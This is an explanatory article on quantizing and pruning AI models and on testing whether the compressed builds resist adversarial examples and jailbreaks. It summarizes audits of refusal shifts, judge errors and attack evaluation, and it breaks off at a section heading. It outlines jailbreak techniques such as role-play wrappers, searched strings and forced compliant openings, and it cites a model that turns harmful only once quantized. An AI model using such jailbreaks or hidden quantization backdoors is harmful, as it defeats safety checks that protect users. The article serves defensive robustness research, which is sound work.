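# Repeated attack, testing and retuning of compressed AI models

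## Compression, attacks and the hardening cycle

Model compression reduces the memory and computation needed to run a trained neural network. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Quantization stores those weights less precisely, and pruning removes some of them. The savings often determine whether a model can run on a given machine. *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source compression tool, calculates that a language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 35 at 4 bits and 18 at 2 bits. Using fewer bits per weight can also make the model faster, since the hardware often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them.

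A compressed model may behave differently from the model it came from, including when someone is trying to make it fail. Developers who want a small model that also resists attack therefore work in a cycle of attacking the compressed model, measuring the failures, changing how they compress and train it, and testing again. The "original" is the full-precision, unpruned model they start with, and a "build" is a compressed copy of it made with one method and one group of settings. One original can have dozens of builds.

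### Quantization

Quantization moves each weight to a nearby value on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid has a step of 0.1 and the weight is 0.234. Dividing the weight by the step gives 2.34, which rounds to 2. The file stores the integer 2, and when the model runs, the software multiplies it by 0.1 and computes with 0.2. The error, new value minus old, is -0.034.

Four bits can distinguish 16 integers. If those are the integers from -8 to 7, the grid in the example runs from -0.8 to 0.7, and rounding inside that range is never off by more than half a step, or 0.05. A weight of 0.95 lies outside the range and ends up at 0.7, an error of -0.25. In general,

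$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z),$$

where $w$ is the weight, $s$ the step (or scale), $q$ the stored integer and $\hat{w}$ the value the model actually computes with. The zero point $z$ shifts the grid for weights that do not centre on zero; in the example it is 0. The clamp operation cuts off anything beyond the smallest and largest available integers.

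A wide step covers extreme weights but rounds all the others more crudely. Most quantizers for language models therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own step. Smaller groups fit the weights better, but storing the extra steps takes space. For example, a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights raise a nominal 4 bits per weight to 4.5. Developers can also quantize the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. This is harder because activations change with every input and a few can be far larger than the rest.

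Rounding every weight to its nearest grid point treats all errors as equally bad, though some barely affect a layer's output and others change it a great deal. Many quantizers therefore use calibration data, a small sample of example inputs. The software runs the sample through the model, records the inputs $X$ that reach each layer, and looks for quantized weights $\hat{W}$ that keep the layer's output close to what the original weights $W$ produce:

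$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \lVert X\hat{W} - XW \rVert^2 .$$

GPTQ, a common quantization method for language models, works from this objective. AWQ, another such method, uses calibration activations to decide how to rescale weights before rounding. With both methods, the choice of calibration sample affects the build's weights.

All of this can happen after training, in minutes or hours and without the original training data. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights while the model is still learning. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software usually keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights. On each pass it rounds a copy, computes the model's output with the rounded values, and applies the resulting correction to the master. Corrections too small to move a weight to the next grid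 point accumulate in the master copy instead of being lost.

Training relies on gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if values within the grid's range had not been rounded. An attacker who follows gradients also encounters these zero gradients and may wrongly conclude that the model is robust, a problem called gradient masking. Quantization-aware training often recovers accuracy that quantization after training loses, especially at very low bit widths, but Ichikawa and colleagues note that it can take hundreds of GPU hours.

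### Pruning

Pruning amounts to multiplying the weights by a mask of ones and zeros. Take four weights, 0.50, -0.02, 0.31 and 0.01, and the mask 1, 0, 1, 0. The result is 0.50, 0, 0.31, 0, and the sparsity, the share removed, is 50%. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \lVert m \rVert_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i).$$

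Here $\theta$ is the $p$ weights, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model is on input $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, and the constraint allows at most $k$ weights to be kept. Nobody solves this exactly, because even with 100 weights there are about $10^{29}$ ways to keep half. Practical methods use shortcuts, and the simplest removes the weights closest to zero. Methods can prune before, during or after training. A common recipe is to train the full network, prune it, and then train it a little more (fine-tuning) to recover lost accuracy.

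Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It gives the most freedom in choosing what to remove, but the remaining weights are scattered through memory, and *SparseDecoding* (2026) notes that this causes indirect memory access and scheduling overhead. A matrix that is half zeros may therefore run much less than twice as fast. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as rows, channels or image filters, and leaves a smaller network of ordinary shape. One simple version for image classifiers adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter and deletes the filters with the lowest totals, along with the parts of the next layer that read their output. Structured pruning makes the network faster, but *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes that without fine-tuning it tends to lose more accuracy than unstructured pruning. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps two weights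 in every group of four, a pattern that chips from several makers can exploit directly.

Calibration data matters here too. SparseGPT and Wanda, two pruning methods for language models, estimate which weights are important from a small sample, typically drawn from the pre-training data. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) warns that such a sample may fail to represent much of what the model knows. The methods can therefore underestimate the importance of a weight that matters only for inputs missing from the sample.

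### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

The attacks covered here change only the model's input, not its weights. An attacker can fool an image classifier with an adversarial example, which is an ordinary image with a small, carefully chosen change that makes the model mislabel it. Under a common rule, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack.

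Language models trained to refuse harmful requests can also fail through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get them to comply anyway. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally describes an attacker who transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a new prompt. The attacker might wrap the request in a role-play, add a string of characters found by computer search, or spread the request over several turns of conversation. Many attackers use a second language model to rewrite the prompt until it works.

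A person or, more often, another model judges whether an attack worked. The judge compares the reply with the original harmful request, because the transformed prompt may no longer resemble it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so it depends on the judge as well as the model. Developers also track over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

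Neither robust accuracy nor attack success rate means much without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, though often many times. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its reply. This exclusion matters for compressed models because many of them run on the user's own phone or laptop, and somebody who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Hardening against prompts therefore helps mainly where the attacker can reach the model's input but cannot alter the model.

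### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The standard way to make a classifier more robust is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that an attack has produced against that same model. Mathematically it is a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

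The inner part searches for the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss on each input. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on these changed inputs. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the inputs don't change and this is ordinary training.

For a neural network the inner maximum is too hard to find exactly, so developers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the clean input, or from a random point near it, PGD repeats three steps:

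1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the model more wrong.
2. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. If any pixel is now further than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.

In one formula, with $t$ counting the repetitions,

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

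In *Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) used 20 repetitions with a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$ and a maximum change of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031), on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. A pixel that starts at 0.500 and moves upwards at each repetition reaches 0.530 after three. The fourth takes it to 0.540, and the projection lowers it to 0.531. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each image needs 20 gradient computations before each weight update.

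PGD finds a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one. Robust accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack may give a lower measurement. Piras and colleagues say that evaluating with a single attack is often unreliable, and they recommend AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

The same procedure does not quite work for text, because a word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Attackers on language models instead search over words, characters or whole prompts. Developers can still train against the attacks this search finds, and the two nested problems keep the same structure.

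### Why compression reopens the question of robustness

Even if a developer has attacked the original model thoroughly and is satisfied with the result, the compressed build may still be vulnerable. It has different weights, which were usually chosen without regard to attacks. Quantization is designed to reproduce the original's outputs on representative inputs, and pruning is designed to keep the loss low on ordinary data. Attackers deliberately look for unrepresentative inputs, and a build that behaves well on average can still fail on those.

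*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that quantized models inherit the original model's vulnerabilities and add weaknesses of their own. In an extreme case it cites, an attacker prepares a language model that looks benign at full precision but turns harmful once quantized, so no test of the original's behaviour would reveal the problem.

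Compression can also weaken refusals without any sabotage. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized builds of six language models with the 16-bit version, or with the most precise version available. In nine builds, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ build of a Llama model with about a billion weights, which would have passed a check of quality alone because its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8 points. By contrast, six builds in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed their judged refusal rates by less than 3 points each. The study covers models of up to about 7 billion weights and tests refusal only on plain harmful requests, so it does not measure resistance to optimized jailbreaks.

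Thorsteinsson and colleagues tested two small image classifiers and found that robust accuracy fell markedly after pruning or quantization. Ordinary accuracy also fell, so the loss of robustness might only reflect general damage from compression. The researchers then fine-tuned compressed versions of adversarially trained networks. Fine-tuning on clean images, the usual repair after compression, restored ordinary accuracy but substantially reduced robustness. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples instead raised robust accuracy. The usual repair can therefore undo earlier hardening, at least in networks of this size.

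Compression can make a model either less or more resistant to attack. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, come close to arguing that it always weakens a model, which they call the "Security-Efficiency Paradox". They say that rounding errors add to an attacker's perturbation from layer to layer, and that pruning methods discard the weights behind refusals because those weights contribute little to ordinary text prediction. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they don't determine how large the effect will be in a particular build, or even its direction. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the results for quantization after training inconclusive, and cites one study in which quantization made models more resistant to attacks carried over from another model but less resistant to direct ones. Refusals can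 even become more frequent. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that neither bits per weight nor likelihood on ordinary text predicted the change, so developers have to compare each build with its original.

### The cycle

In each round of the hardening cycle, the developer attacks the current build, measures how often the attacks succeed and how much ordinary performance and over-refusal have changed, adjusts the settings, and tests the new build. Rounds continue until the results are acceptable or the budget runs out. Published experiments mostly examine one part of this cycle at a time, and some of the most relevant ones use uncompressed models.

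The settings are whatever the developer can change between rounds. For quantization, they include the bit width, the group size, the calibration data and which layers stay at higher precision. For pruning, they include the sparsity of each layer and the rule for scoring weights. Adversarial training adds the attack budget $\varepsilon$, the number of PGD iterations and the length of training. These choices interact, so a layer that works at 4 bits may no longer do so after half its weights are pruned.

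Every change also creates a new model. Moving from groups of 128 weights to groups of 64 makes the software recompute the quantization steps throughout the network, so many weights change value. Test results for the previous build are then evidence about a similar model. They may well still hold, but the new build is untested until somebody attacks it again, preferably with attacks designed against that build.

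A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of attacks may end up with one that resists those attacks and few others. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. Careful developers therefore keep some attacks out of both training and the choice of settings, and use them to check whether the model also resists attacks it was not tuned against.

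## Comparing a compressed model with its original

To find out how compression affected a model's resistance to attack, the developer gives the original and the compressed model the same prompts, labels every reply, and compares the labels prompt by prompt. If attacks succeed against a 4-bit build 35% of the time, that rate alone doesn't show the effect of compression, because attacks might succeed just as often against the original. Even a clear gap between the two rates might be due to chance.

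### Counting the changes in pairs

Kaya ran this comparison on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In one test the original Llama model and its 4-bit build each answered 400 jailbreak prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The original complied with 180 prompts (45.0%) and the build with 139 (34.8%). Prompt by prompt, the counts were:

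| | Build complied | Build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

On 333 prompts both models received the same label, so those prompts contribute nothing to the difference. The other 67 split 54 to 13. If compression had no net effect, each of the 67 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 67 fair tosses would split at least this unevenly:

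$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{67}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{67} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-7}.$$

Chance is a very poor explanation for a split like that. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original complied, $c$ the number on which only the build did, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n} = \frac{13-54}{400} \approx -10.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n} = \frac{67}{400} \approx 16.8\%.$$

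The shift is the change in the rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changed. The 95% interval for this shift is -14.0 to -6.2 points.

Pairing gives a more precise estimate because some prompts are much harder to refuse than others, and both models receive the same prompts. Treating the two sets of 400 replies as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 3.4 points, while the paired calculation gives about 2.0. With only 100 prompts and the same churn, the interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, and the comparison could easily miss a real shift of 5 points.

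A developer with several builds will run several tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one test in twenty will look significant even when nothing has changed. Kaya therefore uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. A non-significant result doesn't show that the two models behave alike. Kaya claims that they do only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero.

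### Labels that flip at 8 bits

Many labels change even under compression that does almost no damage, so the 67 changed labels are less alarming than they look. Kaya measured this with 8-bit builds in a test called the forced start. The software begins the reply to a harmful request with the first eight tokens (words or word fragments) of a compliant reply from a copy of the model whose refusals have been disabled. The model then continues from there. The test measures how readily the model complies after such an opening, across 562 requests.

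Rerunning the same 16-bit weights reproduced every reply exactly, so the software added no randomness. The 8-bit builds assigned almost exactly the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did, but only 8% of their replies matched the original's word for word in Qwen2.5-3B, 35% in Llama-3.2-3B and 7% in Qwen3-4B. The judged label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, in the same order. The overall rates shifted by only +0.7, -1.2 and -1.2 points, and all three intervals included zero.

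Kaya attributes the flips to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights reverses their order, and the rest of the reply then differs. Under a forced start, many replies are close to the border between complying and refusing, so this difference may turn one into the other. Random sampling also produces flips. When the original Llama model answered the same prompts twice with sampling switched on, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of labels, and the original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%.

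One changed reply is weak evidence that compression had an effect. The developer expects no net effect from an 8-bit build, so the 4-bit shift should be clearly larger than the 8-bit shift before it is attributed to compression. On the 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama's shift was -1.3 points at 8 bits, with an interval that included zero, and -10.3 points at 4 bits.

The null needs checking as well, because 8-bit compression can itself change how often a model refuses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights using LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. One, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused about 10 points more often at 8 bits, a significant change. The labels also depended on which prompts the software processed together. Shuffling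 the order of 520 prompts changed 35 of that model's labels at 8 bits and one at 16 bits. Abbas and colleagues recommend running one prompt at a time, or at least using the same batches at every precision. Kaya's 8-bit builds are a better null because they round only the weights.

Answers also change in this way on ordinary benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that accuracy stayed within 1% for most combinations of quantization method, model and task, while many individual answers flipped. Even Llama 2 with 70 billion weights changed roughly 3 to 8% of its answers at 4 bits. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports an extreme case in a reward model, which scores replies so that a developer can choose the better of two. After 4-bit quantization, the model reversed 3.99% of its choices, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because harmful and helpful reversals almost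 cancelled out.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits Kaya found two shifts too large for the null to explain, and they went in opposite directions.

When the opening words of its response were forced, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 points (interval 2.8 to 9.8). Among the responses whose label changed, 68 changed to harmful and 33 changed from harmful. By the equivalence test, the other two models' rates stayed within 5 points of their originals. On the 400 jailbreak prompts, where the model chose its own opening words, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 10.3 points and Qwen2.5-3B's did not change significantly.

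Kaya held out these 400 prompts and first looked for effects on 200 others, where compliance fell by 14.5 points in Llama and rose by 10.0 in Qwen3-4B. On the held-out prompts, the Llama effect persisted, but the Qwen3-4B effect shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. Using new prompts was an important safeguard because anyone who searches many builds and prompt sets for the biggest change will tend to overestimate it.

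Llama's drop doesn't necessarily mean the compressed build is safer, because the build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, against 9.5% for the original). Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. This comparison was exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017, but it suggests that the build reacts more to the style of a request without being better at recognizing harm. The drop also depended on how the reply began, and almost disappeared, at -1.3 points, when Kaya forced both Llama models to open with "Sure, here is" on the same 400 prompts.

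### Does the pattern of the rounding error matter?

A 4-bit build differs from its original by a small error in every weight. Any disturbance of that size might push Llama towards refusal, in which case the direction of the change would be a property of the model. Alternatively, the direction might depend on the particular pattern of errors. Kaya separated these possibilities with matched perturbations, which are 16-bit models whose weights have been changed by the same amount as in rounding, but in a different pattern.

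For a weight matrix $W$ and its rounding error $E$, the real build computes with $W+E$. The mirror build uses $W-E$, which moves every weight the same distance in the opposite direction. Three shuffled builds rearrange the error values within each group of 64 weights. Three Gaussian builds replace the error with random noise, scaled to match the size of the error in each row. Two more builds use $W+\tfrac{1}{2}E$ and $W+2E$, to test whether a larger error of the same form has a larger effect.

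| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Mirror | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three builds | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and -1.1 for Llama, and both intervals included zero. Reversing the rounding error reversed the sign of the estimate, although neither of the resulting shifts was significant by itself. Scaling the error changed behaviour almost in proportion. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

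That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't show that rounding errors affect the model differently from random disturbances. Single random builds of Llama moved compliance by as much as 7 points in either direction. The six builds have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is a little under two standard deviations from their average. Ordinary 4-bit rounding may be one more disturbance that happened to have a large effect. Kaya's intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between random builds, and six builds are too few to settle the question. Llama's shuffled builds alone also average about half the real shift, so part of its drop may well come from a general tendency to comply less when disturbed.

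Under either reading, a developer who is retuning can't predict the next build's shift from the previous one's. Qwen's forced-start shift was +4.1 points with groups of 32 weights, +6.2 with groups of 64, +8.0 with a mixture of 4 and 6 bits, and -0.7 in MXFP4, another 4-bit format. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0), and Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly.

### How the judge changes the answer

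All these shifts depend on labels, and the labels contain errors. Abbas and colleagues work out when such errors matter. Suppose a detector correctly recognizes a share $s$ of refusals (its sensitivity) and a share $v$ of replies that aren't refusals (its specificity). If the true refusal rate is $\pi$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,\pi + (1-v)(1-\pi).$$

If $s$ and $v$ are the same for both models, and the detector is better than chance, its errors can shrink a real difference but can't create or reverse one. They can do both if the detector's accuracy changes with compression. Suppose both models truly refuse 60% of prompts and $v$ is 90%. If the detector recognizes 80% of the original's refusals but only 70% of the build's, perhaps because the build words them differently, the measured refusal rates are 52% and 46%, and the 6-point difference comes entirely from the detector.

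The first keyword detector that Abbas and colleagues tried found only a third of the refusals in their hand-labelled sample. It missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe, and others because they came after a long preamble. The detector did better on the full set because the sample deliberately included such cases. A corrected version still exaggerated the effect of 4-bit quantization. Averaged over the eight models, it measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals, while the estimate calibrated to human labels was 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, since some of the lost refusals became replies that neither refused nor helped. With just 100 hand-labelled replies, the researchers could not rule out that the labelling errors differed between precisions.

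Kaya's judge made the opposite error and missed harmful replies. It marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labels. Replies stopped after 128 tokens, and many ended just as the model had begun to comply. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas humans also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it.

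Qwen's shift was +19.4 points by human labels, compared with +6.2 by the judge's. The interval for the human estimate runs from 6.0 to 33.4, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled every pair of replies to which the judge had given different labels, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 represents about 16 prompts, so one changed label can move the estimate by nearly 3 points. Kaya was also the only annotator, but did not know which model had written each reply.

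### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

Kadadekar's audit covers more builds than Kaya's study but tests each one less closely. Its 51 rows each represent one model in one format, and six of them are the versions used for comparison. Three automatic scores measure quality: similarity to a reference answer by meaning (BERTScore), similarity by wording (ROUGE-L), and coherence. A build counts as "hidden-danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. The nine builds described earlier meet this definition, and a tenth missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

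The risk was concentrated in certain formats. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The number in a GGUF format's name is roughly its bits per weight.

| Format | Builds | Hidden-danger | Rejected after all checks | Largest judged change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
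| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds were hidden-danger rows, while no Q4_K_M build was, even though all three formats use about 4 bits. The difference could come from the compression method or from the software, since Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and used separate programs for AWQ and GPTQ. Kaya controlled for the software by comparing each llama.cpp build with a 16-bit version also running in llama.cpp.

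Kadadekar reports neither paired counts nor a null, so readers can't repeat the McNemar test. Chance still seems unlikely to explain the losses. The reported losses are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build. If so, the smallest hidden-danger loss is a net 27 refusals. After correction for 45 comparisons, that loss would be compatible with chance only if roughly 65 or more of the 220 labels (30%) had changed. In the eight 4-bit builds that Abbas and colleagues tested, at most 28% of refusal labels changed.

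How refusals are measured is a bigger worry. For one Mistral build, keyword matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. According to Kadadekar, all ten dangerous rows stayed in their categories with the second judge's labels. But the hidden-danger category requires a refusal loss of 10 points, and although its Q3_K_S row is listed with a loss of 13.6, the largest judged change for any Q3_K_S build is 8.2. At least that row's category seems to depend on which measure of refusal the developer uses. The AWQ and GPTQ losses of more than 50 points also appear under the judge.

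### Why quality scores miss the problem

In Kadadekar's data, no quality score had a consistent relationship with safety. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. For example, BERTScore and refusal were positively correlated in three models and negatively correlated in the other three. A quality threshold that worked for one model could therefore give a wrong indication of safety for another.

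Four of the nine failures would have been easy to catch, though. The 2-point quality limit applies only to declines, and these four builds improved on BERTScore by more than 2 points, two of them by more than 8. A developer who investigated large gains in quality as well as large declines would have stopped them. The other five builds changed by no more than 2 points on BERTScore but still lost between 12 and 23 points of refusal.

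Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, fails for a similar reason. It is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so it averages the effect of quantization over a whole text, while the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. Kaya's half-error Llama build raised the average error on the original's own harmless replies by 0.005, which raises perplexity by half a percent. Few developers would notice that, even though the build was already 5.8 points less compliant. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30%, more than any other usable format, but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

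More sensitive measures of difference help with only part of this. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of flipped decisions closely follows the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two models give to each possible output. That predicts churn. The shift also depends on which way the flips go, and *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the two with a simple formula:

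$$\text{build's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N},$$

where $V$ is the number of flips among $N$ questions and $f$ is the share of flips from wrong to right. With 67 flips in 400, the score can rise by 16.8 points, fall by 16.8, or stay where it was. Among builds that remain close to their original, the paper finds that the apparent link between a small divergence and good task results disappears.

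A model can choose safe answers on a multiple-choice test and still write unsafe ones, so a safety test can miss the problem if it doesn't examine what the model writes. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, included a Llama model with 8 billion weights whose refusals had been deliberately disabled. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the intact model. When both models wrote free answers to difficult questions, 93% of the intact model's answers were judged safe, compared with 63% of the disabled model's.

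Quality scores also depend on the scoring rule. Abbas and colleagues scored one 4-bit build in two ways on the same hallucination test questions, without changing the weights. They measured a gain of 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, and a loss of 13.6 points when they asked the model for the letter of the right option.

### Why the audits disagree

Kaya and Kadadekar both conclude that developers have to test refusals directly, but they disagree about how compression usually affects them. Kadadekar highlights frequent and sometimes enormous losses, especially with AWQ and GPTQ, while Kaya found one moderate loss, one moderate gain and one model with no clear change. *Q-resafe* (2025) is closer to Kadadekar and reports that every quantization method in its audit weakened safety.

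The two studies report conflicting results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ build refused 22.7 points less often than the original, and the GPTQ build refused 20.9 points less often. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. Both studies compressed the same model using methods with the same names, but Kaya used different software, so the builds are not the same. If the calibration data also differed, the rounding errors would differ further.

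Kharinaev and colleagues also suggest that the choice of quantization method doesn't reliably predict how safe a compressed model will be. They first tested four methods on two models, then extended the audit to 66 quantized variants, including some made with quantization-aware training, and found no method that was consistently safest. In the first round, the 4-bit method QUIK kept the Llama model's share of safe answers at 93%, while AWQ lowered it to 89.5%. The order reversed with a Mistral model, where AWQ lowered the share by less than 2 points and QUIK by more than 8. Five human annotators labelled answers from some of the Llama builds, and the automatic judge agreed with them 92% of the time, so judging errors probably don't explain the reversal.

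The choice of prompts affects whether a study can detect increases or decreases in refusal. Kadadekar's tests include AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions that many chat models almost always refuse. Abbas and colleagues measured a 99.8% refusal rate on that set for the original Qwen2.5-1.5B, which leaves compression almost no room to increase it. Kaya's original Llama model complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so its rate could change substantially in either direction. Kadadekar's categories also make increases in refusal harder to detect, because a build counts as over-refusing only if its quality also drops by at least 5 points. A build like Kaya's Llama, which refused more with little loss of quality, would not count.

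Quantization can make a model refuse harmless prompts more often or less often. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised the rate of these refusals by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average over eight models changed by half a point, so the average alone would have hidden both changes.

*QuantiBias* (2026) offers a theory of which behaviours survive quantization. Suppose a model prefers refusing to complying by a margin $m$, and quantization adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to that preference. The chance that the decision flips is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is about 0.1% when the margin is three times the noise and about 31% when it is half the noise. Refusals of direct harmful requests, which have wide margins, should therefore survive, while decisions on borderline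 requests should be more likely to flip. In the paper's experiments, refusals did hold, while biased free-form answers became more common.

The theory fits the Q4_K_M results, where Kadadekar and Kaya agree that little changed. It doesn't easily explain why refusal rates fell by 20 to 60 points in some AWQ and GPTQ builds, unless their errors were unusually large or far from random. Some of those builds may have been defective. Kaya discarded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it could barely predict text, but Kadadekar's Llama builds scored well on quality, so the same check would not have excluded them.

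Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ files could be run on Kaya's prompts, alongside a 16-bit baseline in the same software and with one judge for all the replies. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the builds and how much from the tests.

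## Attacking compressed models without being misled by rounding

The comparisons so far gave every model the same fixed prompts. An attacker instead searches for inputs that make a particular model fail, so a developer must do the same to learn how well a build resists attack. A weak search makes the build look stronger than it is. The developer then keeps settings that only appeared to help, tunes the next build from them, and measures later rounds against an inflated baseline.

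The error can be large. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) attacked image classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and a maximum change of 8/255. The full-precision network fell to 0% robust accuracy, while a version with 1-bit weights kept 26.98%. A developer relying on these figures would choose the 1-bit network. But when Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the network's outputs inside the attack, with the same steps and limit, the 1-bit network also fell to 0%.

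### Where the gradient disappears

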